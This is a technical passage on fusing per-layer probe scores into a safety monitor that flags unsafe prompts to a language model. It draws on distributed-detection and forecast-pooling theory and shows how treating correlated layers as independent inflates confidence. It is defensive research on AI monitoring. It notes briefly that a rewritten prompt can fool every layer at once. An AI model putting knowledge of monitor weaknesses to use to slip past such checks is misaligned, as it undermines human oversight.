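The Chair–Varshney weights depend on detection rates, which sensor engineers often can't measure. A radar's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and noise, while its detection rate depends on the strength and distance of an unknown target. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi, 2016) therefore treats the Chair–Varshney rule as an upper bound on performance and the counting rule, which needs neither rate, as the usual fallback. A developer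 with only ordinary traffic can similarly measure each layer's false-positive rate but not its detection rate.

There is something between the two. In *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), the same two researchers derived a rule that needs only the false-positive rates and is optimal for very weak signals. If the votes arrive without transmission errors, it adds up

$$\frac{u_\ell-P_{F,\ell}}{\sqrt{P_{F,\ell}(1-P_{F,\ell})}},$$

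which is each vote measured in standard deviations among safe cases. Layer A's vote would count 1.8 times as much as B's, fairly close to the 2.4 of the full rule. Their simulations used ten sensors with independent errors. With very noisy radio links, the rule nearly matched the full rule for identical sensors and lost moderately for unequal ones.

Copied layers distort the results of all three rules. In the example above, entering layer B ten times turns a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for "unsafe" into 128 to 1 for "safe".

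### What the independence assumption costs

*Design and performance analysis of a fully distributed source detection algorithm* (2019) notes that most published designs assume independent measurements or ignore the dependence between them, which markedly degrades detection. The example of 32 layers with a separation of 1.5 and a within-class correlation of 0.9 shows how large the error can be. *On Bandwidth Constrained Distributed Detection of a Deterministic Signal in Correlated Noise* (2019) uses the same model for sensors, with a known signal, identical sensors, and Gaussian noise that has the same correlation between every pair of sensors.

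The sum of the 32 log-likelihood ratios is too large by a factor of $1+(L-1)\rho=28.9$, as the effective number of layers implies. If every layer's score is exactly at the unsafe mean, each log-likelihood ratio is 1.5 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 1.125. The sum is then 36, or odds of about 4 quadrillion to 1, while the correct value is 1.25, or odds of about 3.5 to 1.

The effect on decisions depends on how the designer sets the threshold. Suppose 1% of prompts are unsafe and the monitor should flag a prompt when it is more likely unsafe than safe. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 99. On 10,000 prompts, monitors based on the two calculations would behave very differently.

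| Assumption about the layers | Average score needed to flag (safe mean = 0, unsafe mean = 1.5) | Unsafe prompts caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.85 | 75 | about 1,850 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 3.52 | 2 | 1 |

When the monitor treats the layers as independent, 96% of the prompts it flags are safe, although the designer meant to flag only prompts that were probably unsafe. When it uses the correct correlation, it hardly ever flags anything, because 32 layers this similar rarely provide enough evidence to overcome odds of 99 to 1 against a prompt being unsafe.

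Setting the threshold from the scores of known safe prompts avoids the error. In this symmetric case, the summed ratio and the correct ratio rank prompts in the same order, so at a measured false-positive rate of 1% both flag the same prompts and catch 23% of the unsafe ones. The odds given by the summed ratio are still wrong by many orders of magnitude, so the fused score can't be read as a probability. The rankings match only because the layers are interchangeable. When some layers are better than others, or more strongly correlated, a sum that ignores the correlations also ranks prompts badly.

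### The best weights for correlated scores

We shift and scale each layer's score so that safe cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unsafe cases then have the mean vector $\delta=(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L)$. We assume both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with ones on the diagonal and the within-class correlations between layers elsewhere. *Distributed Detection over Random Networks* (2010) models sensors the same way, with a fixed signal under each hypothesis and Gaussian noise whose correlations reflect, for example, how densely the sensors are packed.

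The logarithm of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

$$\Lambda=-\tfrac12(s-\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\delta)+\tfrac12 s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}s-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The squared terms in $s$ cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the scores minus a constant. The weights and the resulting separation are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\qquad \delta_S=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

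The Neyman–Pearson result implies that no rule of any form does better on scores with these distributions. If the scores aren't Gaussian, these weights still give the largest separation of any weighted sum. The 2013 work on unknown detection rates compares fusion rules by the square of this separation, which engineers call deflection.

If the layers are independent, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and each layer's weight is its separation. Weighting by quality can matter even then. In *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Nurellari, Aldalahmeh and colleagues (2015) simulated ten sensors with independent noise of different strengths, and an equally weighted sum did worst of the six rules they compared. The gap between it and the other rules closed as the false-positive rate rose, but remained at the low rates where a safety monitor has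 to work.

Their optimal rule also handles two classes with different spreads. An intruder's signal raised both the mean and the variance of the measurements, so the squared terms did not cancel as they would with equal variances, and the best rule added up weighted squared distances. Layer scores may well behave like this, since unsafe prompts can be more or less varied than safe ones. To find out, a designer would have to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class.

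### Why a useful layer can get a negative weight

With two layers, the formula becomes

$$w_1=\frac{\delta_1-\rho\,\delta_2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \delta_S^2=\delta_1^2+\frac{(\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Let layer 1 have a separation of 1.5 and layer 2 a separation of 1.2. The table shows how the best weights change with the correlation.

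| Correlation ρ | Weight of layer 1 | Weight of layer 2 | Separation, best weights | Separation, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | −0.79 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 3.69 | −2.31 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 15.68 | −14.32 | 2.52 | 1.35 |

At a correlation of 0.9, layer 1 alone gives a separation of 1.50. The best weights raise this to 1.54, while averaging the two layers lowers it to 1.39. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate is about 20% with layer 1 alone, 22% with the best weights and 17% with the average, so adding a decent second layer with equal weight makes this monitor worse.

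Layer 2 is a useful detector on its own, but its weight is negative because, among prompts with the same layer 1 score, the unsafe ones score lower at layer 2. For example, if a safe prompt scores 1.5 at layer 1, that score is all error, and because the layers share most of their errors, layer 2 should score about 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If an unsafe prompt scores 1.5 at layer 1, that is an ordinary score with no error in it, and layer 2 should score about 1.2. A layer 2 score that is high relative to the layer 1 score therefore suggests that something harmless has raised both.

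For example, a prompt that scores 1.5 at layer 1 and 1.2 at layer 2 has odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of "unsafe". If the layer 2 score is 2.0 instead, the odds fall to 1.7 to 1.

The weight changes sign where $\rho=\delta_2/\delta_1$, here at 0.8. At that point layer 2 adds nothing to layer 1, and beyond it the fused separation rises again. As the correlation approaches 1, the two errors become nearly identical, so subtracting one score from the other leaves the difference of 0.3 between the two signals almost free of noise, and in theory detection becomes perfect. Yagnik (2019), in *Decentralized Detection With Correlated Gaussian Observations*, notes that strong correlation can help detection when the fusion centre has the full measurements, although people have long accepted that correlation hurts it.

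For neighbouring layers of a language model, negative weights would probably be common. If two layers have a correlation of 0.95, the weaker one gets a negative weight when its separation is more than 5% below the stronger one's. But the gain depends on very precise numbers. If two layers have a correlation of 0.999 and separations of 1.50 and 1.49, a difference that most test sets are too small to detect, the formula gives them weights of 5.75 and −4.25. Swapping the two separations would swap the weights. The designer has to estimate $\Sigma$ and $\delta$ from limited data, and the inputs may later change. Either problem can make these large opposing weights harmful.

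### Correlated votes

Correlation is harder to handle when each layer sends only a yes-or-no vote. Thirty-two layers can produce $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, voting patterns, and computing the exact likelihood ratio requires the probability of each pattern in each class. *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions* (Drakopoulos and Lee, 1991) derives the best way to combine votes when the sensors' thresholds are fixed and the correlations between votes are known.

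Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, generalised Chair and Varshney's rule with an expansion that starts from independence and adds corrections. Let $p_i$ be the probability that layer $i$ votes "unsafe" in a given class, and let $v_i=(u_i-p_i)/\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ be its standardised vote. Then, within that class,

$$P(u)=\prod_i p_i^{u_i}(1-p_i)^{1-u_i}\Big[1+\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}\,v_iv_j+\sum_{i<j<k}r_{ijk}\,v_iv_jv_k+\cdots\Big],$$

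where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between two votes and the later coefficients describe dependence among three or more. When all of them are zero, the bracket equals 1 and the Chair–Varshney rule returns.

The correction works when one layer is a copy of another, so that $r_{12}=1$. If both vote "unsafe", $v_1v_2=(1-p)/p$, so the bracket equals $1/p$ and the probability is $p^2\times 1/p=p$, the same as for one layer. Patterns in which the copies disagree get a probability of zero. The second copy therefore adds no evidence. However, 32 layers need 496 pairwise correlations per class and more than 4 billion coefficients in all. Designers can drop the higher-order terms, but the shortened formula may give some patterns negative probabilities.

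If all layers have the same detection rate and the same false-positive rate, and every pair of votes has the same correlation, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of "unsafe" votes, so a simple counting rule still works (Pratas, Marchetti and colleagues, 2009, *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments*). But each additional vote adds much less evidence than it would if the votes were independent. Suppose each of the 32 layers votes "unsafe" when its score is above 0.75, halfway between the class means. If all 32 vote "unsafe", the independence formula gives odds of about $10^{17}$ to 1, but with a correlation of 0.9 between the scores, the correct odds are about 7.5 to 1.

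Sundaresan, Varshney and Rao combined correlated votes using less information. Their method uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. It requires the distribution of each sensor's measurements but no prior knowledge of the joint distribution. The user still has to choose a family of copulas, which means making an assumption about how the sensors fail together.

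Correlation also changes how each layer should turn its score into a vote. Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000), in *The good, bad, and ugly*, studied what they considered the simplest meaningful case, two sensors with correlated Gaussian noise that each send one bit. For some signal strengths and correlations, the best design is the usual single threshold at each sensor. For others, it is best to ignore one sensor, or to give a sensor two thresholds, so that its vote changes twice as its score rises. Neither happens when the sensors are independent. In what they call the ugly cases, the best fusion rule is an exclusive-or, which raises a flag when exactly one sensor votes "yes" but not when both do.

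The exclusive-or rule exploits the same cancellation as a negative weight. Suppose the two separations are 1.5 and 1.2, the correlation is 0.999, and the scale of possible scores is divided into strips 0.3 wide. Each sensor votes "yes" if its score falls in an odd-numbered strip. In safe cases the two scores are nearly equal, so they usually fall in the same strip and the votes agree. In unsafe cases the scores differ by about 0.3, so they usually fall in adjacent strips and the votes disagree. Yagnik reports that the rule's error rate approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1, provided that the signals at the two sensors differ.

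Finding such designs for many sensors is very hard. In *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling*, Rao, Shen and colleagues (2018) count $2^{2^L}$ ways to map $L$ votes to a decision, or about 4.3 billion for five sensors. Viswanathan and Varshney count 7,581 for five sensors if a "yes" may never count against "unsafe", but that restriction rules out the exclusive-or. Even with the fusion rule fixed, the computing time of earlier algorithms for dependent sensors grew exponentially with the number of sensors. Rao and colleagues reduced this to linear growth by evaluating the rules on random samples, though in general their method finds only a local optimum.

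A safety monitor can avoid most of this. Sensors send votes to save power and bandwidth, but the layer scores are all on one computer already, so the monitor can use the full scores. Under Gaussian assumptions, the best rule is a weighted sum of the scores with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Julier and Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 for networks in which two estimates may share data that nobody has kept track of. Let $a$ and $b$ be two estimates of the same quantities, with error covariances $A$ and $B$ and an unknown correlation between their errors. The fused estimate $c$ and its stated covariance $C$ are

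$$C^{-1}=\omega A^{-1}+(1-\omega)B^{-1},\qquad c=C\big[\omega A^{-1}a+(1-\omega)B^{-1}b\big],$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The usual formula for independent estimates is the same except that both weights equal 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so the method never counts more than one estimate's worth of evidence.

In return there is a guarantee. As long as $A$ and $B$ don't understate the errors of $a$ and $b$, $C$ doesn't understate the error of $c$, whatever the correlation. For a single quantity the proof is short. The fused error is largest when the two errors are perfectly correlated, and its variance is then

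$$C^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt A}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt B}\right)^2\le C^2\left(\frac{\omega}{A}+\frac{1-\omega}{B}\right)=C,$$

because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

The price is clearest with a single quantity. Treat $s_\ell/\delta_\ell$ as an estimate of a number that is 0 for safe prompts and 1 for unsafe ones. Its error variance is $1/\delta_\ell^2$, so for the two layers with separations of 1.5 and 1.2,

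$$C^{-1}=2.25\,\omega+1.44\,(1-\omega).$$

The usual choice of $\omega$ minimizes $C$, which here means $\omega=1$, so covariance intersection puts all the weight on layer 1 and drops layer 2. For a single yes-or-no question, the method amounts to choosing the best layer.

Covariance intersection can do more when the estimates cover several quantities. Suppose one layer estimates how harmful a request is (variance 1) and how far the user has disguised it (variance 4), and another layer has the two variances reversed. With $\omega=0.5$, the fused variance is 1.6 for both quantities. The fused variance would be 0.8 if the designer knew that the errors were independent.

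The idea extends from covariances to whole probability distributions. Instead of multiplying two densities, as one would for independent evidence, the designer takes a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_\omega(x)\propto p_a(x)^{\omega}\,p_b(x)^{1-\omega}.$$

For Gaussian densities this gives exactly the covariance intersection formulas. If $x$ has only the two values "safe" and "unsafe", it gives a weighted average of the layers' log-likelihood ratios:

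$$\Lambda_\omega=\sum_{\ell=1}^L\omega_\ell\Lambda_\ell,\qquad \omega_\ell\ge0,\qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^L\omega_\ell=1.$$

When all 32 layers score at the unsafe mean, the average is 1.125 regardless of the correlation. The table compares this average with the sum and the correct value.

| Correlation ρ | Sum of the ratios | Correct value | Average of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 1.125 |
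| 0.2 | 36 | 5.00 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2.18 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 36 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Averaging understates the evidence only slightly if layers are as strongly correlated as 0.9, but it discards most of the evidence if they are nearly independent.

If each layer's likelihood ratio is correct, averaging their logarithms limits false alarms however the layers depend on one another. Each ratio has an expected value of 1 among safe prompts, so by Hölder's inequality their weighted geometric mean has an expected value of at most 1. At most 1% of safe prompts can therefore have a fused ratio of 100 or more. The sum of the log-likelihood ratios has no such guarantee, and in the 32-layer example about 19% of safe prompts reach a ratio of 100. But a threshold based on the guarantee alone is extremely cautious. The averaged ratio reaches 100 for only 0.003% of safe prompts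 and 0.7% of unsafe ones, whereas a threshold set by measuring safe prompts would catch 23% of unsafe prompts while flagging the permitted 1% of safe ones.

The guarantee covers safe prompts as a group, so the average can still overstate the evidence for a particular prompt. In the two-layer example with scores of 1.5 and 2.0, the layers' log-likelihood ratios are 1.13 and 1.68. Their plain average is 1.40, but the correct value is 0.55, because the high layer 2 score points to a shared error. No average with non-negative weights can reach 0.55, because it can't go below the smaller ratio.

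Entering layer 2 ten times separates the rules for full scores, again with a correlation of 0.9.

| Rule | Separation, each layer once | Separation, layer 2 entered ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Sum or plain average of log-likelihood ratios | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Covariance intersection, smallest $C$ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The sum and the plain average share a row because they rank prompts identically and differ only in the odds they give. The copies don't affect covariance intersection because adding a copy cannot make $C$ smaller. The last rule uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which doesn't exist when there are exact copies, so the designer has to delete them or use a generalised inverse.

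### How layers differ from sensors

None of these formulas depends on where the scores come from, so they apply to layers without modification. The intuitions behind them transfer less well, because each sensor makes its own observation of the world, while every layer processes the same prompt.

Viswanathan and Varshney describe a serial network in which each sensor combines the previous sensor's decision with its own observation and passes the result on. A language model's layers also pass results forward, but unlike a sensor, a layer has no observation of its own to add.

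Sensor errors and probe errors also have different origins. Much of a sensor's error is physical noise that changes from moment to moment, and *Distributed Detection over Random Networks* assumes that this noise is independent over time. Engineers can therefore reduce the error by measuring again, and in Nurellari and colleagues' simulations, more samples per sensor improved detection under every rule. But running the same prompt through the same model again gives the same layer scores, apart from rounding, so repetition does not correct a probe that is misled by a feature of the prompt.

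Engineers can also reduce correlation by moving sensors apart. Choosing widely spaced layers may help with errors that arise in particular layers, but not with a misleading phrase in the prompt. An enemy who jams one radar leaves the others working, but someone who rewrites a prompt to fool the monitor changes the input to every layer.

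## Pooling rules from forecast aggregation

Statisticians and economists have worked for decades on combining several probability estimates of the same event into one, such as different weather services' forecasts of rain or different analysts' estimates of the chance that a peace deal will hold. Forecasters are more like a network's layers than radars are, because they mostly work from the same information. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues point out in *Forecast combinations* (2022) that forecasts built on overlapping information with similar methods rarely err on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors seldom cancel.

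A probe's output $p_\ell$ is a forecast of whether the prompt is unsafe, expressed as a probability. The probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the prompts to which it gives 70% should be unsafe. Most results in this literature assume that every forecaster is calibrated. Probes often aren't, but the assumption helps separate the errors that pooling causes from those already in the inputs.

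### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{lin}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^L w_\ell\,p_\ell,\qquad w_\ell\ge 0,\quad \sum_{\ell=1}^L w_\ell=1.$$

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{log}})=\sum_{\ell=1}^L w_\ell\operatorname{logit}(p_\ell).$$

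For a yes-or-no question, covariance intersection leads to the same rule. The two pools differ most when one layer is very confident, such as when four of five equally weighted layers give 10% and the fifth gives a much higher probability.

| Fifth layer | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 21% |
| 99% | 28% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 28% | 41% |
| 99.9999% | 28% | 73% |

In the linear pool, one layer of five can never move the result by more than 20 percentage points. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, and a single probability of exactly 0 or 1 overrides all the others. If the fifth probe is calibrated even at 99.9999%, only one in a million prompts with that score is safe, and both pools give far too low a probability that the prompt is unsafe. If the probe reached that figure by extrapolating beyond its training data, the linear pool limits the resulting error.

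The choice of pooling rule also affects which prompts a monitor flags. If all five layers give a prompt 35%, both pools give it 35%. It then ranks above the prompt in the last row under the linear pool (35% against 28%) but below it under the logarithmic pool (35% against 73%).

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, explains that the linear and logarithmic pools both minimise the average distance to the individual forecasts, with distance defined by a scoring rule. The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), leads to the linear pool. The logarithmic score, the penalty used in logistic regression, leads to the logarithmic pool. But the logarithmic score's distance is asymmetric, and measuring it in the other direction leads back to the linear pool, so this argument doesn't settle the choice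 between them. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 assessment that most applications still focus on the linear pool.

### The average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens.

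Take an event with a base rate of 50% and two forecasters, each with a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts 70% or 30%, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 70%, the average is 70%, but the true probability is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=84\%.$$

The general proof is short. Let $y$ be 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for safe ones. If $p_\ell$ is calibrated, the average of $y$ at each value of $p_\ell$ is $p_\ell$ itself, so $\operatorname{Cov}(y,p_\ell)=\operatorname{Var}(p_\ell)$. For the linear pool $\bar p$ this gives

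$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,\bar p)=\sum_\ell w_\ell\operatorname{Var}(p_\ell)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)+D,\qquad D=\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb E\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big].$$

If $\bar p$ were calibrated, its covariance with $y$ would equal its variance. But $D$, which measures how much the forecasts disagree, is positive unless they always coincide. The best straight line for predicting $y$ from $\bar p$ therefore has a slope of

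$$b=1+\frac{D}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)}>1,$$

so outcomes vary more steeply than the average does. With the two clues, $D=0.0168$ and the variance is 0.0232, so $b=1.72$. Moving the average of 70% away from 50% by that factor gives 84%, the correct answer. Krüger extends the result to a broad family of scoring rules and likewise finds that the amount of underconfidence depends on disagreement.

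This has a useful consequence for layers. If the $L$ layers' probabilities have equal variances, every pair has a correlation of $r$ over all traffic, and the weights are equal, the slope becomes

$$b=\frac{L}{1+(L-1)r}.$$

That is the formula for the effective number of layers, with the correlation over all prompts in place of the within-class correlation. For 32 layers with $r=0.95$, the slope is 1.05. The theorem applies to layers, but averaging them does little harm to calibration when they nearly always agree. A developer can also compute $b$ from unlabelled traffic, because neither $D$ nor the variance depends on the outcomes. The result relies on the assumption that each layer is calibrated on that traffic.

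### Extremizing

The usual remedy is to push the pooled forecast away from the base rate, which forecasters call extremizing. With a base rate of $\pi$ and a multiplier $m$, the extremized logarithmic pool is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi)+m\left[\sum_\ell w_\ell\operatorname{logit}(p_\ell)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi)\right].$$

Setting $m=1$ leaves the pool unchanged. In the two-clue example, the logarithmic pool also gives 70%, and $m=2$ raises it to the correct 84%. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, the correct answer would be 70%, so the correct multiplier would be 1.

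No one can tell from the forecasts alone which case applies. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The pooled probability should also be 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips of the same coin.

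Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014. First, each forecaster knows that others have information they lack, and so forecasts closer to 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) recount this argument in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, concluding that a simple average then misses some of what the crowd knows. Second, random error near the end of the probability scale mostly pulls forecasts towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 99%, and errors shift two forecasters' log-odds by +2 and −2. They give 99.9% and 93.1%, which average 96.5%. The logarithmic pool avoids this distortion because the two shifts cancel, giving 99%.

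Probes can be noisy in the same way, but the argument from missing information only partly applies to them. Forecasters who read different newspapers each lack some of the others' information, whereas the probes' inputs are all computed from the same prompt.

Satopää and colleagues cite work by Mellers and others showing that extremizing can improve pooled forecasts of international events. They also cite an aggregator that extremizes the average log-odds with a multiplier from a logistic regression. Ranjan and Gneiting instead passed the linear pool through a flexible curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. When both of the curve's parameters equal 1, the result is the plain linear pool (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011). Like other recalibration methods, this method requires past cases with known outcomes.

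### Counting the base rate once

The formula for extremizing subtracts the base rate before multiplying and adds it back afterwards. Leaving out this step can reverse a verdict.

A calibrated layer's log-odds are the sum of the base rate's log-odds and the layer's own log-likelihood ratio:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_\ell)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi)+\Lambda_\ell.$$

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes the base rate as the basic information that all forecasters share. Adding the log-odds of $L$ layers therefore counts it $L$ times. For layers that are independent within each class, the correct combination removes the surplus copies:

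$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\sum_{\ell=1}^L\operatorname{logit}(p_\ell)-(L-1)\operatorname{logit}(\pi).$$

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, state this rule in terms of probabilities and point to earlier work by Bordley.

Suppose 1% of prompts are unsafe and two layers each give a prompt a 10% probability of being unsafe. Each layer's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 121:99, a probability of 55%. Adding the two log-odds without subtracting the prior log-odds gives odds of 1:81, or 1.2%, which is lower than either layer's estimate. If both layers rely on the same evidence, the combined probability is 10%.

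Designers often train probes on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so the probabilities reflect a base rate of 50% rather than that of real traffic. The same evidence then gives 92% at each layer. The designer should subtract the log-odds of the training base rate from each layer's log-odds, combine the remaining evidence, and add the log-odds of the traffic's base rate once. The subtraction changes nothing here because the log-odds of 50% are zero. For independent layers, the result is again 55%.

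### The partial-information model

Satopää and colleagues wanted to explain extremizing, which they considered a widely used but ad hoc practice. Earlier models treated each forecast as a noisy measurement of one true probability, so averaging was the natural way to remove the noise. Their model instead attributes differences between forecasts to differences in what the forecasters know.

The model has a large pool of tiny pieces of information, some positive and some negative, with Gaussian totals. The event happens if the whole pool sums to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum over a share $\kappa$ of the pool and gives the correct probability for that sum. Any two forecasters have a fraction $\eta$ of their information in common. The best pooled forecast then multiplies the average of $\Phi^{-1}(p_\ell)$, a scale very similar to log-odds, by

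$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\kappa}}{\sqrt{1-\kappa\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\eta}.$$

If two forecasters each see 30% of the pool of information and both forecast 70%, the pooled forecast is 70% when they see the same information, 77% when half of it overlaps, and 92% when none does. The 92% is higher than the 84% from the two clues because the pieces of information in the pool jointly determine the event, so the two forecasters together leave less of it unknown than either does alone.

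The factor $\gamma$ has the same form as the effective number of layers, but $\eta$ is an overlap across all cases, not a correlation of errors within a class. The overlap and the correlation are nearly equal when each forecaster sees only a small part of the pool.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The 44 participants were "superforecasters", whom the Good Judgment Project had selected for their accuracy in the previous year. They forecast 123 events, such as France withdrawing at least 500 troops from Mali by a set date, and each event received an average of 24 forecasts.

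| Pooling rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always the observed base rate | 0.152 |
| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Average of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The model did best, and it estimated $\kappa$ and the overlap from each event's forecasts, without using outcomes. It was also better calibrated than the averages and separated the events that happened from those that didn't slightly more clearly. The margin is small for a sample of 123 events, of which only 23 occurred. The model also assumes a base rate of 50%, so it pushed forecasts away from 50% rather than the actual rate of 19%.

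They also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. They attribute this to team members being well informed and sharing what they know, so each forecast already contains most of the group's information.

### The multiplier for layers

Layers are an extreme version of such a team. In the Gaussian model with equal separations and a within-class correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the correct pooled forecast is

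$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi)+L_{\text{eff}}\cdot\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Lambda_\ell.$$

This is exactly an extremized logarithmic pool with equal weights and the effective number of layers, $L_{\text{eff}}$, as its multiplier. The equivalence holds for every combination of scores, even when the layers disagree. The table shows the result when 32 layers all give 70% and the base rate is 50%.

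| Within-class correlation ρ | Correct multiplier | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | over 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the evidence from the 32 layers supports 84%, the same as for two people with separate clues. At 0.9, it supports 72%, only two points more than a single layer. A multiplier of 2 would give 84% in the second case, so multipliers that suit crowds of people with different sources would make a monitor overconfident.

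The same holds when unsafe prompts are rare. If the base rate is 1% and all 32 layers give 10%, a multiplier of 1.11 yields 13%.

Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging for forecasters who work closely together, and methods that produce more extreme forecasts for those who study separate sources. Averaging also suits probes on one model, because they have little separate information to combine.

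### Guarantees when nobody knows the overlap

Choosing any of these multipliers requires knowing how the forecasters' information overlaps. Researchers studying robust aggregation look for rules that limit the combined forecast's worst-case error.

Arieli and colleagues consider someone who sees forecasts for a single event and knows neither the base rate nor the experts' track records. They compare this person with an omniscient expert, who sees all the underlying evidence and knows how it relates to the outcome. The regret of a rule is its expected squared error minus the omniscient expert's, in the worst case allowed. Their results for two experts follow.

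| Relation between the experts | Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Always 50% | 0.25, the best possible |
| One has all the other's evidence and more | Plain average | 0.0625 |
| One has all the other's evidence and more | The more extreme forecast | at least 0.0714 |
| One has all the other's evidence and more | Precision-weighted average | 0.0225, the best possible |
| Independent given the outcome | Independence formula, with the average forecast as base rate | 0.0260 |

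The 0.25 in the first row comes from a case like the request that is unsafe when it has exactly one of two features. Each expert sees one feature and can only forecast 50%, while the omniscient expert sees both and knows the answer. No rule that uses only the forecasts can recover the answer.

The plain average does worst when one expert knows nothing and the other knows the outcome. One forecast is then 50% and the other is either 0% or 100%, so the average is always off by 25 points, which is a squared error of 0.0625. The precision-weighted average reduces this worst-case error by weighting each forecast $x$ in proportion to $1/[x(1-x)]$, or to the square root of that when the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. For forecasts of 60% and 95%, it gives 89%, while the plain average gives 78%.

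For two independent experts, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) reports that a 2025 method reaches 0.0226.

The middle rows apply to the complete activations of two layers, because the later layer adds no evidence to the earlier one, but they don't apply to probes on those layers, since each probe can use only part of its layer's information.

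With many independent experts, the best guarantee gets worse and approaches 0.25, the value for ignoring them all. Arieli and colleagues explain this with an example in which three quarters of a very large group forecast 75% and the rest forecast 25%. This pattern means the event is happening if the base rate is 50%, but the same pattern means it isn't if the base rate is 70% and the evidence is different. A monitor's designer avoids this ambiguity by knowing the share of unsafe prompts in the training data.

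Neyman and Roughgarden allow any number of experts and a much wider range of overlap, provided that an additional expert's evidence is worth less when more is already known. Their formal version of this condition rules out cases like the one with two features. They compare a pooling rule with a person who has all the experts' evidence and knows exactly how it fits together. They measure how much that person would reduce squared error compared with always forecasting the base rate, and what share of that reduction the rule is guaranteed to achieve. The figures below for 32 experts follow from their formulas.

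| Experts | One expert at random | Average | Average, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |
| 32 | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The rule in the last column requires the base rate. It multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by 1.29 for two experts and 1.70 for 32, and this factor approaches $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ as the group grows. Without the base rate, no rule can guarantee more than $2/L-1/L^2$, which leaves little room to improve on the plain average.

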